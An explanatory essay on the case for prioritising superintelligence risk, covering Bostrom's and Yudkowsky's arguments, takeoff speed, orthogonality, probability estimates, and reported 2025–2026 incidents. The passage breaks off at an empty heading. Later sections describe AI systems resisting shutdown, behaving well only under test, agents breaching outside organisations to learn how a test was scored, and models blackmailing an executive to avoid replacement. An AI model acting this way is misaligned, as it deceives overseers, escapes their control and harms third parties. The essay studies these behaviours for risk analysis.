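# Whether altruists should make superintelligence a priority, and how motivated reasoning can delay accepting the case

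## The question and the two books behind it

Some people who want to do the most good with their money or careers think that preparing for machine superintelligence should come before most other causes. The Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. Many supporters belong to effective altruism, a project and community devoted to using evidence and reasoning to do the most good with given resources. Their case goes back largely to two books, Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) and *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), a collection he edited with the astrobiologist Milan Ćirković. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence, contributed two chapters to the collection.

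The view has critics. People argue about whether its claims are true and about why others believe or disbelieve them. To explain others' beliefs, they often appeal to motivated reasoning, in which the wish to reach a particular conclusion affects how a person seeks, weighs or remembers evidence.

### What it takes to be a priority

A problem is a priority for altruists if the next pound or year of work does more good there than it would elsewhere. This is a much stronger claim than that the problem matters. People who work on cause prioritisation make these comparisons, usually by asking how large a problem is (its importance), how little anyone is doing about it (its neglectedness) and how much extra effort helps (its tractability).

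Suppose a woman in a small town has one free Saturday to volunteer. The river floods the high street every few years, and an overgrown hedge at the school crossing hides oncoming cars. The floods do far more harm, but the council already employs a team of engineers to deal with them, and her help would hardly speed their work. Nobody has touched the hedge, and she could cut it back by noon, so the hedge is the better use of her Saturday. Now suppose she learns that the floods start at a single blocked drain, which the engineers have overlooked and which she could clear just as quickly. Clearing the drain would then do more good than cutting the hedge. Advocates of preparing for superintelligence think they have found something like the drain, a neglected part of a very large problem where a few people can make progress.

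The good that an extra pound does is the product of three factors, one for each test: the good of solving one per cent of the problem, the percentage of the problem that a one per cent rise in resources would solve, and the percentage by which an extra pound raises those resources. The last factor measures neglectedness. A gift of £1,000 raises the resources of a field that spends £10,000 a year by 10 per cent, and those of a field that spends £10 million by 0.01 per cent. A cause can therefore lose priority because it has received more money, even if it is as important as before. The best cause can also differ between people, since the best place for a donor's pound may be a poor place for a trained nurse's working year.

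Since nobody knows in advance how an effort will turn out, altruists usually compare options by expected value. Bostrom gives the recipe in his account of an ideal decision-maker: take every way the world could turn out, multiply its value by its probability given the action, and add up the products. In symbols,

EV(a) = Σ P(w | a) × V(w),

where a is the action and w runs over the possible worlds. A one-in-ten chance of saving 1,000 lives has an expected value of 100 lives, and so beats a certainty of saving 50. For superintelligence the probabilities have to be credences, meaning the probabilities that a person assigns to a claim, because there is no run of past cases to count. Philosophers dispute whether the rule still holds when a minute probability multiplies an immense stake, and some resistance to the case is really resistance to the rule.

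### The two books

*Global Catastrophic Risks* came out in July 2008 with a foreword by the astronomer Martin Rees. It covers risks of serious harm to human well-being on a global scale. Seth Baum (2009), in *Review of: Global Catastrophic Risks*, reports that the editors set the threshold at roughly 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage. Existential risks are a much narrower category, limited to risks of human extinction or of permanently and drastically destroying humanity's potential. The Second World War killed about 60 million people, far more than the editors' threshold, but left humanity's long-run prospects intact.

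Baum counts 25 authors and 22 chapters in the book. After introducing long timescales, biased judgement and methods of risk analysis, it covers thirteen hazards, one per chapter, grouped into risks from nature, from unintended consequences and from hostile acts. Artificial intelligence is listed under unintended consequences, with climate change, pandemics, high-energy physics experiments and social collapse. Baum thought that studying the hazards together was the only way to see which was most pressing, and he agreed with what he took to be the book's basic message, that nothing was more important than reducing such risks. Because that message applies to all the hazards, a reader who accepted it would still have to argue for putting AI ahead of engineered viruses or nuclear war.

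In his chapter *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* (2008), Yudkowsky surveys experiments on human error, from overconfidence to the neglect of scale, and considers how such errors might distort estimates of catastrophic risk. Baum summarizes his other chapter, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), as arguing that AI is very hard to assess and might eventually either destroy humanity or, if its makers get it right, protect humanity from all the other hazards in the book. Yudkowsky's draft of that chapter (2006) opens with the warning that by far the greatest danger of AI is that people conclude too early that they understand it.

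*Superintelligence* devotes all 328 pages to a subject that took up one chapter of the earlier collection. Bostrom starts with the history of AI research, then considers how people might reach superintelligence, what forms it might take and how fast the final stage might be. He adopts the mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 argument that, because designing machines is itself an intellectual task, a machine better than people at every such task could design still better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. In the next chapter he considers whether the first project to reach superintelligence would gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. The book also includes his earlier arguments about what goals such a system would have. The best known are the orthogonality thesis (almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal) and instrumental convergence (very different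 goals lead to the same intermediate aims, such as acquiring resources).

Few people were working on the risks of advanced AI when Bostrom and Yudkowsky began. The founders of AI research expected machines with human-level intelligence within a couple of decades, but Bostrom writes that for the most part they did not consider that their work might be risky. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (John Burden and colleagues, 2023) traces the organised work to two small institutions: the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which Yudkowsky founded in 2000, and the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which Bostrom founded in 2005. Yudkowsky's institute at first meant to build advanced AI safely, and only later turned to the dangers of anyone building it. In 2009, Baum listed AI among the "exotic" hazards without strong institutional research support. Yudkowsky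 noted that psychologists had not yet run experiments on how people think about existential risk in particular, so he had to borrow from the general literature on error.

*Superintelligence* changed this somewhat. Burden and colleagues report that the book received wide media coverage and praise from Bill Gates and Elon Musk, and that research and funding then grew rapidly. They think the publicity may have contributed. Machine learning also advanced in those years, so it is hard to tell how much of the growth was due to the book. Whatever the cause, a donor cannot use Baum's 2009 description to judge how neglected the field is now.

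### Four premises

The case that altruists build on these books comes down to four premises.

1. People may build superintelligent systems within a time that matters for decisions made today.
2. Such systems may go very badly for humanity by default, that is, unless somebody takes effective steps to prevent it.
3. The loss would then be exceptionally large.
4. Extra altruistic money or work changes the odds by enough to do more good than the alternatives.

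The premise about timing usually concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that can do most intellectual tasks about as well as a person. Bostrom does not think progress would stop there, and compares human level to a small station that the train is likely to pass without slowing. Whether an arrival date is soon enough to matter depends on how long the preparations take. A machine sixty years away would still be relevant if the safety work needed fifty years, but much less so if it needed five.

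Whether things go badly by default depends largely on alignment, the task of making an AI system pursue the aims that its developers or users intend. Burden and colleagues define it in terms of the values of a particular person, an institution or humanity at large. The choice matters because a system could do what its owner wants and still greatly harm everyone else. If alignment turned out to be easy, or if companies had to solve it to sell anything, disaster would not be the default and altruists' help would add little.

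The death of everyone now alive would be an exceptional loss on almost any moral view. Longtermism, the view that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority, makes the loss far larger because it also counts the generations who would never live. People who aren't longtermists can still accept the premise, but for them the stakes are smaller and do less to offset low probabilities elsewhere in the argument.

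An argument for making a risk a priority needs a premise that extra effort would reduce it. *Global Catastrophic Risks* contains a chapter by the physicist Fred Adams on the fate of the universe, from which Baum concludes that humanity appears doomed in about 10⁴⁰ years, when protons decay. The loss would be total, but the premise plainly fails because no donation would change the outcome.

A formula shows how the premises combine. If p is the credence that superintelligence arrives within the relevant time, d is the amount by which a given sum of money lowers the chance of catastrophe if it does arrive, and L is the size of the loss, then the expected gain from spending the money is roughly p × d × L. The case succeeds if this exceeds what the same money would achieve elsewhere. The value of d can't exceed the default risk of catastrophe. As an invented example, suppose p is one half, £1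 million lowers the chance of extinction by one in ten million, and L is the 8 billion people now alive. The expected gain is 400 lives at £2,500 each, which would be cheap. If the same £1 million lowers the chance by only one in a billion, the expected gain is 4 lives at £250,000 each, and plenty of ordinary charities could do better. Both values of d are too small to tell apart by intuition, and no experiment has settled which is nearer the truth. A person may therefore accept that superintelligence is coming, that it is dangerous and that extinction would be the worst thing ever to happen, and still reasonably give her money to malaria nets.

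This last step, comparing work on superintelligence with other uses of money, is easy to overlook. Bostrom writes that the prospect of an intelligence explosion would deserve to "be examined with the utmost seriousness" even if people knew its probability to be moderately small. Given the stakes, that is hard to dispute, but it is a claim only about how much thought the subject deserves.

### Reasons for a belief and causes of it

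An engineer who has spent ten years learning to build clean water systems might hear the case for superintelligence and reject it because she thinks present AI methods cannot lead to general intelligence. If she is right about the methods, that is a reason to reject the premise about timing. She may also have been quick to find the argument convincing because she would hate to think her ten years had gone to the second-best cause. Her argument could be correct even if this reluctance helped cause her belief, because her reluctance has no bearing on what neural networks can do.

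Yudkowsky, citing the psychologist Thomas Gilovich, describes how such a cause can work. A person asks whether the evidence *allows* her to accept a conclusion she would like to believe, but whether it *compels* her to accept one she would rather not. Each question is reasonable, and she may answer both honestly, so she seldom notices that choosing between them according to what she wants to believe distorts her judgment.

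After listing many such errors, Yudkowsky warns readers not to use the list to dismiss ideas that make them uncomfortable, because any true idea that does so will seem to fit the pattern of some psychological error. He says that anyone who suspects an opponent of bias should first show where the opponent has the facts wrong, and "if there are no factual errors, then what matters the psychology?" His example is a novel in which an asteroid destroys civilisation. A critic may be right that the book is a symptom of its author's inability to cope with modern life, but one has to study astronomy and the historical record to find the yearly probability of an asteroid strike.

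The rule protects both parties. Burden and colleagues recall that Rees likened belief in a coming "singularity", a point of runaway technological progress, to belief in the Rapture, when Christ is supposed to gather up the faithful. He did so five years before he wrote the foreword to *Global Catastrophic Risks*. The comparison may help explain why the idea appeals to people, but it does not show that the idea is false. Similarly, a critic who points out that Yudkowsky and Bostrom both founded institutes whose existence depended on the subject being important has not addressed any premise of the argument.

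Yudkowsky's rule needs one qualification, which he partly supplies himself. Most people cannot check a technical argument about AI and must take someone's word for part of it. He points out that anyone who reads an expert's estimate of a catastrophe is trusting that the expert did not look a little harder for mistakes in equations whose results he disliked. In such cases the causes of the expert's belief matter, because they affect how much evidence his word provides. If he would call superintelligence harmless whether or not it was, his saying so is no evidence either way. Listeners should then keep the credence they had before, rather than swing to the opposite view, as people tend to when they have just caught someone in a bias.

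Saying that motivated reasoning delayed a person's acceptance of the case assumes that the evidence already warranted accepting it. This has to be shown from the premises before the person's motives can explain why they accepted it late.

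## Why a superintelligent system might act against human interests

The premise that superintelligent systems may go very badly for humanity by default rests mainly on the middle chapters of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. He argues that the first such system may become powerful enough to shape the whole future, and that it could easily have goals unrelated to human welfare. He adds that almost any such goal would give it a reason to gather resources without limit, including those that people are made of and depend on. Bostrom concludes that extinction is "a plausible default outcome", but admits that the reasoning has loose ends.

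The conclusion requires fewer assumptions than he makes. People would be in grave danger if they could no longer stop a system, or a group of systems, whose aims conflicted with human survival. For that to happen, the systems must gain enough power, their aims must leave out human welfare, and people must fail to notice and correct the problem in time. The change doesn't have to happen as fast as a weekend, and no single machine has to rule the world, although either would make it harder for people to recover from a mistake.

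### Ways of outdoing people

Bostrom describes three forms of superintelligence. A *speed superintelligence* does everything a human mind can do, but much faster. At ten thousand times human speed, it could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. A *collective superintelligence* consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing system across many fields. Bostrom imagines a planet with a million times Earth's population. If one in 10 billion people were a scientist of Newton's rank, 700,000 of them would be alive there at once. A *quality superintelligence* is at least as fast as a person and thinks better, as people think better than chimpanzees.

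Higher quality of thought, greater speed or larger numbers would each be enough for the argument, since a system with one of these advantages could in time develop the others. Quality is the hardest to reason about because nobody has met a mind much cleverer than the cleverest people. Speed and numbers are more modest assumptions. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a processor runs through about 2 billion cycles a second. This comparison overstates the machine's advantage because a brain does many things at once, but it suggests that machines could think faster than people. Increasing numbers is easier still, since anyone can copy a program onto as many computers as they can pay for. Even if no intellect could be much better than a genius, there could still be a million genius-level systems working without sleep.

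### How quickly a system might improve

Bostrom calls the passage from human level to radical superintelligence the takeoff. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. To compare them he uses a simple relation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance, or dI/dt = O/R.

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort a given improvement takes. At first the effort comes from the developers and the rest of the world. Later the system may contribute more than all of them together, a point Bostrom calls the crossover. He describes the relation as qualitative, because nobody has a unit for any of the three quantities.

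A small example shows how much depends on recalcitrance. Suppose a system does all the work of improving itself and uses all its ability to do so, so that O = I. Its ability starts at 1 and grows at first by 1 unit a year.

| Recalcitrance as ability grows | Growth per year | Ability doubled after | Eight times after | A thousand times after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises in proportion (R = I) | 1 | 1 year | 7 years | 999 years |
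| Stays constant (R = 1) | I | 8 months | 2 years 1 month | 6 years 11 months |
| Falls in proportion (R = 1/I) | I² | 6 months | 10½ months | just under 1 year |

If recalcitrance, the difficulty of improving the system, stays constant, ability grows at an ordinary compound rate. If recalcitrance falls, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and the formula gives infinite ability after a year, though a real machine would reach physical limits first. In Bostrom's version, people keep helping at a steady rate, and the system doubles its capacity every 18 months until the crossover. The next doubling takes 7.5 months, and capacity has grown a thousandfold just before 18 months after the crossover. But if recalcitrance rises in step with ability, the system gains only one unit a year forever, even though it works on itself the whole time, so self-improvement alone does not produce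 an explosion.

Bostrom gives several reasons to expect low recalcitrance (resistance to improvement) near human level. Once the software works, its owners can buy more computers to run it. A system that learns to read with real understanding could absorb whole libraries in weeks. If a single missing insight has been holding back progress, finding it could take the system straight past human ability. Bostrom also borrows Yudkowsky's argument that people misjudge the scale of intelligence. They put the village idiot and Einstein at opposite ends, though the two are almost at the same point on a scale that includes mice. Progress that looked negligible for years could then cross the human range very quickly. Bostrom thinks a fast or moderate takeoff is more likely than a slow one, but he does not rule out a slow one.

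A commentator in the online reading group *Superintelligence 6 intelligence explosion kinetics* found this case weak, because spare hardware and unread libraries can each boost a system only once, and developers have probably used both already. Language models support the point about libraries. Their developers train them on a large part of the public Internet from the start, so the first system to reach human level will already have been trained on much of it. Bostrom concedes that the first such system may come from a large project using expensive supercomputers, which nobody could cheaply multiply by a thousand.

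The philosopher David Thorstad goes further in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He argues that good ideas get harder to find as a field advances, and notes that it now takes about 18 times as many researchers to keep doubling the density of computer chips as it did in the early 1970s. This corresponds to rising recalcitrance in the table. He also points to bottlenecks. If thinking takes nine-tenths of the time needed to build a better model and waiting for experiments takes the other tenth, even infinitely fast thinking would speed up the process only tenfold, because the waiting would remain.

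The chip figures also slightly support the other side, since the doublings continued for decades while the number of researchers grew. Human researchers take about 25 years to raise and train, but a company could copy an artificial one in minutes. The outcome depends on whether research effort grows faster than the difficulty, and we can't determine that from a general principle about diminishing returns.

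Yudkowsky answers doubts about how fast an AI could improve itself with an analogy to the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. The physicists spent weeks stacking uranium and graphite by hand, slowly raising k, the average number of further fissions that each fission caused, towards 1. Below 1, every chain reaction dies out. At k = 0.9994, one fission leads on average to about 1,700 in all. Fermi's pile reached 1.0006, and its neutron intensity doubled every two minutes until he shut it down. Yudkowsky concludes that slow research can produce a fast process, and that a tiny difference in how many further improvements each improvement triggers can determine whether the process dies out or keeps accelerating.

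This is a good answer to anyone who infers a slow takeoff from the slow history of AI research, but it isn't evidence that AI has such a threshold. Fermi could measure k and calculate which layer of the pile would bring it to 1, but nobody can yet do the same for a program that improves programs. Thorstad's objections make the fastest scenarios less likely. A slower takeoff would help a great deal, because people could try safety methods one after another and learn from the failures. But a takeoff of twenty years could still end with systems that nobody can stop. Even with the tenfold limit in the example above, a decade of progress would take only a year.

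### From ability to power

Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage as a lead in technology and other resources large enough to achieve complete world domination. In six twentieth-century military and space technologies he examined, the runner-up followed the leader by 1 to 60 months. A takeoff lasting days would be shorter than most of those gaps. A slower takeoff might also finish before a rival caught up if it sped up towards the end. Suppose that a system takes nine months to go from human level to the crossover and three more to reach strong superintelligence, and that its nearest rival is six months behind. The leader finishes three months before the rival reaches the crossover.

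Having such a lead does not guarantee being able to use it. The United States had the atomic bomb four years before the Soviet Union but did not take over the world. Bostrom would answer that an atomic bomb cannot design a better one, so the American lead did not widen by itself. This answer assumes a fast takeoff, so the objections to a fast takeoff apply here too.

In *Why Altruists Should Perhaps Not Prioritize Artificial Intelligence*, Vinding disputes the step from intelligence to power. He is replying to Lukas Gloor, who argues that altruists should make AI their priority and defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Vinding thinks that people who argue this way switch between that meaning and a narrower one, cognitive ability. He points out that if everyone woke up tomorrow with an IQ of 200, cars would go no faster and power stations would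 produce no more energy. Clever people could not improve these machines without limit either, because most engines and power plants already achieve 15 to 40 per cent of the maximum efficiency that physics allows, so their efficiency can double only once or twice more. Computing power has grown exponentially for decades while economic growth has stayed roughly steady or fallen slightly.

*Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* argues that Bostrom says far too little about what intelligence is. He defines it as "something like skill at prediction, planning, and means–ends reasoning in general". But that describes thinking, and a separate argument is needed to show how much a system can do in the world by thinking.

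Yudkowsky writes that people who say intelligence is no match for a gun talk as if guns had grown on trees. Early humans had no claws or armour to speak of, and an observer would have seen no hint that they would one day drive tanks. Vinding can reply that the tank was the product of thousands of years of accumulated culture, tools and cooperation, rather than of any individual brain. He finds it very hard to imagine another agent seizing control of infrastructure that so many people run together.

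I think Vinding is right that defining a system as very clever does not make it powerful. His argument is strong against an overnight takeover from a single laboratory, but weaker against the danger as a whole. A system can overpower people without exceeding the physical limits on technologies such as steam engines, because power over others depends on being ahead of them. A small army with modern weapons can beat a large one without them. Companies and governments may also hand over control gradually, by letting AI systems run laboratories, factories and weapons because the systems do it well. In that case, no machine would have to seize the infrastructure. Even if no single system won, several competing systems with different aims might leave people with very little.

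### Why intelligence would not supply good goals

According to the orthogonality thesis, people can't count on a powerful system to care about them, though one that did might be the best thing that ever happened to them. Bostrom thinks a machine could be superb at planning while valuing only the decimal places of pi. Some might call such a machine irrational or say it has missed something important about ethics, but in his view, that kind of failure would not make its plans any less effective.

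In his chapter for Bostrom and Ćirković's collection, Yudkowsky explains why people find this hard to believe. Humans evolved to predict other humans by imagining themselves in their place, and they automatically do the same with things that are nothing like them. He describes an experiment by Barrett and Keil, whose subjects firmly believed that God could attend to many events at once but, when retelling stories about God, had him deal with one event at a time. Other subjects heard the same stories about an imaginary supercomputer called Uncomp and made the same mistake to a lesser degree. Yudkowsky's other example is the covers of old science-fiction magazines, where giant insects carry off women in torn dresses. The artist found the woman attractive and assumed without thinking that the insect would too.

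He thinks human minds occupy a tiny part of the space of possible minds, and that two AI designs might differ more from each other than a person does from a petunia. This is a reason not to picture AI as either a wise old man or a resentful slave.

Yudkowsky also describes a mistake that can undermine the case for danger, which he calls the "Fallacy of the Giant Cheesecake". Someone reasons that because a superintelligence could bake cheesecakes the size of cities, the future will be full of enormous cheesecakes. This reasoning leaves out any motive for baking them. His first serious example of the fallacy is the argument that people should not build a powerful AI because it could wipe out humanity.

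Bostrom uses instrumental convergence to explain why a superintelligent system might act against human interests without hating humans. He lists intermediate aims that would help with almost any final goal: staying in existence, keeping one's goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources. A machine whose goal is to calculate digits of pi needs computers, which need energy and matter. It also has a reason to prevent anyone from switching it off or changing its goal, since it would then calculate fewer digits.

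Bostrom qualifies the argument for instrumental convergence in several ways. A machine might let its developers switch it off if it expected them to build a successor with the same goal. Further expansion may not be worthwhile for a machine that faces equally powerful rivals. The argument is strongest for a system that has no serious rivals, can expand easily and has a goal it can always pursue a little further. But even a system that cared only about one small region of space could use outside resources to calculate better plans for it or build stronger defences around it. This gives the system a reason to take more, though other parts of its goals might outweigh that reason.

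The argument's weak point is the step between the two theses. Orthogonality is a claim about which minds are possible, and we can infer little from it about which ones developers will build. Bostrom fills this gap by saying that it is technically much easier to build a machine that values digits of pi than one that values human welfare, so without special effort the first superintelligence may well have some such arbitrary goal. This was a natural assumption in 2014, when people pictured programmers writing the goal in code.

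### Two ways to get the goal wrong

Yudkowsky distinguishes failures in choosing a goal from failures in building a machine that pursues it. In a *philosophical failure*, the developers build what they meant to build, but it was the wrong thing. His example is a programmer who believes in a political system such as communism and makes a machine that brings it about. The early communists were mostly idealists who wrongly expected their system to make people happier and richer. A machine with communism as its fixed goal could not correct their error, because its goal would be communism itself, not the happiness and wealth it was meant to produce. Yudkowsky proposes giving the machine those ends as its goal and letting it revise its beliefs about how to reach them.

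In a *technical failure*, the machine does not do what its developers think it does. Yudkowsky tells the story of an army project to train a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks. The network made no mistakes on photographs the researchers had held back for testing, but did no better than chance when the Pentagon tried it. The tank pictures all came from cloudy days and the others from sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. He warns that the story may be apocryphal, although errors of this kind are common.

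He applies it to a proposal by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard, who wanted machines to learn to recognise human happiness from faces and voices and then to value it. While such a machine was weak, it could produce smiling faces only by pleasing people. A superintelligent version might cover the galaxy with tiny pictures of smiles, if the learned category included them. Hibbard objected that the tank example does not apply to reinforcement learning in general, since in his design people's expressions of agreement would keep correcting the machine's concept of happiness. That would help as long as the machine could not produce those expressions in some other way.

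Bostrom gives similar examples. A machine told to make people smile may paralyse their faces into grins, and one told to make them happy may put electrodes in their brains. He and Yudkowsky both argue that a superintelligence would know what its makers had meant but would still act on the goal it has, because knowing what someone else intended does not change that goal.

### Whether a system that learns its goals would become ethical

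Steve Petersen, a philosopher who takes Bostrom's warning seriously, thinks this picture leaves out something hopeful. *Superintelligence as superethical* (Petersen, 2016) starts from Bostrom's admission that nobody can write a complicated goal out in code. Even "maximise paperclips" is far too vague. It doesn't specify whether to count staples, paperclips 20 nanometres long that could never hold paper, or paperclips that nobody is left alive to use. If only useful paperclips count, the famous machine that turns the world into paperclips becomes much less threatening. Since no programmer could answer all such questions beforehand, the machine would have to learn what its final goal is.

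Petersen suggests that a machine could learn a final goal by using coherence, the fit among all its beliefs and desires, as its standard for changing goals. He is answering a puzzle about how such learning is possible. If a machine changes its goal because the old one fell short of some standard, then that standard was its real goal all along. Otherwise, the change is arbitrary and the machine has not learned anything. People seem to seek coherence in a similar way when they work out what they really want from life. Petersen thinks Bostrom's preferred design, in which a machine assigns probabilities to many possible goals and updates them as it learns about the world, also looks like a search for coherence.

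Petersen argues from coherence to ethics using Derek Parfit's imaginary man who cares about his future pains except those that fall on a Tuesday. Bostrom thinks such a man could still be perfectly good at choosing means to his ends. Petersen, following Sharon Street, argues that the man looks like two agents in conflict. When he books a painful operation for Tuesday, he knows he will be horrified that day and cancel it, so he has to hire thugs to drag his future self to the hospital. A coherent planner has to cooperate with its later selves, and Petersen argues that a superintelligence would see no sharp line between its own goals and those of others, so its reasoning about goals could become ethical of its own accord.

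Each stage of this argument is open to doubt. Petersen himself cites Allan Gibbard's objection that a Caligula who wanted to maximise suffering could be entirely coherent. Even if a machine needs to cooperate with its later self, it may not need to cooperate with people who are weak and in its way. The argument also covers only complicated goals, so it does not apply to a machine that calculates pi, which has nothing to learn about what pi is. Petersen does show that Bostrom cannot both treat a goal as fixed from the start and say that the machine must discover it. While the machine is still uncertain about its goal, its developers may be able to correct it. This gives some reason to think disaster less likely, but it would be reckless to rely on it.

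### Maximisers and language models

Critics often object that Bostrom describes machines that maximise a single fixed goal, while the most capable systems today developed from language models. Developers first train a language model to predict text, most of it written by people, and then adjust it by rewarding the responses they prefer. Nobody writes down a final goal for it. If asked to make people smile, it will probably suggest a joke, because it has learned what people ordinarily mean by such requests. Its behaviour can also vary a good deal with its instructions.

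The complaint is fair when applied to the examples of electrodes and frozen grins, which depend on a machine taking a crude formula literally. It also weakens Bostrom's reason for expecting arbitrary goals by default, since a system trained on human writing is not a random draw from all possible minds. If a model's goals don't last from one task to the next, it has little reason to protect them.

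But developers now turn language models into agents that carry out long tasks with tools and little supervision, and they train these agents by rewarding success. They can only reward what they can measure, so what they reward may again differ from what they intend. Instrumental convergence can also apply to an agent that doesn't maximise anything. If an agent picks effective means to a distant result, it will sometimes find that access, information or more computing power would help. This weaker assumption supports a weaker conclusion, that agents will sometimes overstep their limits to finish a job. The stronger conclusion, that they would expand without limit, also requires them to have goals that outlast the job.

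### Good behaviour as evidence

Tests might not reveal a system's bad goals before it becomes powerful. Bostrom argues that a system with bad goals that understood its situation would behave well while it was weak, because its developers would otherwise shut it down or change it, and would act on its goals only once nobody could stop it. He calls this the treacherous turn. *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines* reprints a passage in which he imagines decades of self-driving cars and military robots having fewer accidents as they become cleverer. Everyone concludes that smarter AI is safer AI, and the people who warned otherwise have been wrong every time. This conclusion is based on real data, but it no longer holds once a system is clever enough to deceive its testers.

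Passing a safety test is weak evidence that a system has good goals if a system with bad goals would almost always pass too. Suppose a developer thinks a new system is equally likely to have good or bad goals, and that a system with good goals always passes. If a system with bad goals would pass only 20 per cent of the time, a pass raises the developer's estimated probability of good goals from 50 to 83 per cent. If it would pass 99 per cent of the time, a pass raises that estimate only to 50.3 per cent.

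Bostrom's conclusion does not depend on deliberate deception, since developers may also miss a problem because their tests are poor, or see it and carry on because a competitor is close behind. Deception makes the danger much worse by removing the warning signs, but it requires a machine that has lasting goals, knows it is being tested, and hides its aims well from its first attempt. If abilities grow gradually, clumsy attempts at concealment will probably appear long before skilful ones, and people could learn from them. A sudden jump in ability would remove that protection, which is one reason the speed of takeoff matters even though the basic danger does not depend on it.

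### What AI agents did in 2025 and 2026

For most of this argument's history, its supporters had only thought experiments, but they now have some cases. In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while OpenAI was testing their hacking ability. METR, which evaluates AI systems, published a brief independent investigation in August 2026. It found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unapproved channel, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored.

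The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during tests that staff had set up wrongly (Anadolu Agency, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*). The UK government's AI Security Institute ran simulations with an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with some of its safeguards switched off. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the model completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its task in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

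These reports support the modest form of instrumental convergence. While taking a test, the Hugging Face agents sought unauthorised access and information that would help them understand how it was scored. Their behaviour also resembles Yudkowsky's technical failure, since OpenAI wanted to measure a skill and the agents focused on how the test measured it. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that systems trained on human writing will simply do what their developers obviously meant.

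This evidence has limits. OpenAI had set these agents to practise hacking, so part of their readiness to attack came from the task. An agent that broke into a company while doing somebody's accounts would be stronger evidence. If a badly configured test presents a real organisation as a practice target, the breach may be due more to the test's configuration than to the model's aims. The rise from 6.3 to 29.2 per cent contradicts any simple rule that smarter systems are safer, but a more capable model may just be better at completing attacks that both models were equally ready to try. Nobody has published the number of comparable runs in which agents kept to their instructions, so we cannot tell from these incidents how common such behaviour is.

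These reports also leave the larger steps untested. No agent redesigned itself into something far more intelligent or gained lasting control of anything. Hugging Face made the attack public on 16 July, three days after it ended. OpenAI says it traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July and moved to contain them. That response was worryingly slow, but the delay gave the agents nothing like a decisive advantage. The cooperation among hundreds of agents makes Bostrom's idea that copies of a program could work together on a large scale somewhat more plausible. However, about 500 agents did not join in, so the copies were less uniform than he imagined.

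There is even less evidence about goals that last beyond a task. The closest evidence comes from *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), in which Anthropic placed 16 models from several developers in imaginary companies and let them discover that they were about to be replaced. Some of them blackmailed the executive responsible. Anthropic had designed the situation to leave few other options, so the result shows that models can act to avoid replacement but is weak evidence of how often they would. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive about 55 per cent of the time when it stated in its reasoning that the situation was real, and about 7 per cent when it stated that it was in a test. A model that behaves better when it thinks it is being tested has one of the abilities that a treacherous turn would require. It is much harder to find out whether any model has hidden a lasting aim and waited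 for a chance to act on it, because a model that did this successfully would appear to be behaving well.

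## How likely it is, and how soon

People have estimated the probability of catastrophe in two ways, since there are no past cases to count. Some break the catastrophe into steps and estimate the probability of each, while others ask experts or experienced forecasters for an overall judgement. Both methods give numbers that vary enormously from person to person.

### Multiplying the steps

A disaster of the kind Bostrom describes needs several things to happen. Its probability is the chance of the first, times the chance of the second given the first, and so on:

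P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B).

Carlsmith (2022) made an estimate of this sort in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* and put the probability at more than 10 per cent by 2070. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) lists his premises in a table. The first is that it will be feasible to build systems that beat the best people at tasks such as science, strategy and persuasion, and the last is that humanity will permanently lose power. The invented example below loosely follows his steps.

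| Step, if the earlier ones have happened | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| By 2070 people can build systems that outperform the best humans at such tasks | 60% | 80% |
| Companies or governments have strong reasons to use them | 70% | 90% |
| Alignment is so hard that some systems in use have the wrong aims | 40% | 60% |
| Some of those systems seek power on a large scale | 50% | 70% |
| People fail to stop them and lose control for good | 30% | 50% |
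| The loss is an existential catastrophe | 75% | 95% |
| **All six** | **1.9%** | **14.4%** |

Ann and Ben differ by only 20 percentage points at each step, but Ben's final answer is more than seven times Ann's.

The method can lead to two opposite errors. In his chapter on bias, Yudkowsky warns that a long, detailed story feels more probable than a bare one, although each added detail can only lower its probability. Carlsmith worries that people are reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, so adding premises lowers the final estimate. Someone who gives each premise at most 90 per cent, even when practically sure of it, will reach at most 35 per cent after ten premises and 12 per cent after twenty, whatever the subject.

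Carlsmith adds that people may treat the steps as less connected than they are, because they find it hard to imagine that the earlier steps have really happened. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be hard or easy, and each of three failures has a 90 per cent chance if it is hard and 10 per cent if it is easy. Each failure then has a 50 per cent chance overall. The chance of all three is 36.5 per cent, not the 12.5 per cent found by multiplying those chances together, because the first failure is strong evidence that alignment is hard, which makes the other two likely.

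A single chain of premises also leaves out other routes to the same outcome, which is why Carlsmith calls estimates based on his premises lower bounds. Pessimists can instead list the conditions for survival and multiply their probabilities. If humanity needs four things to go right and each has an 80 per cent chance, its chance of survival is only 41 per cent. A careful estimator would do both calculations, guess the overall probability directly, and treat a large gap between the answers as a sign of a mistake.

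### What AI researchers expect

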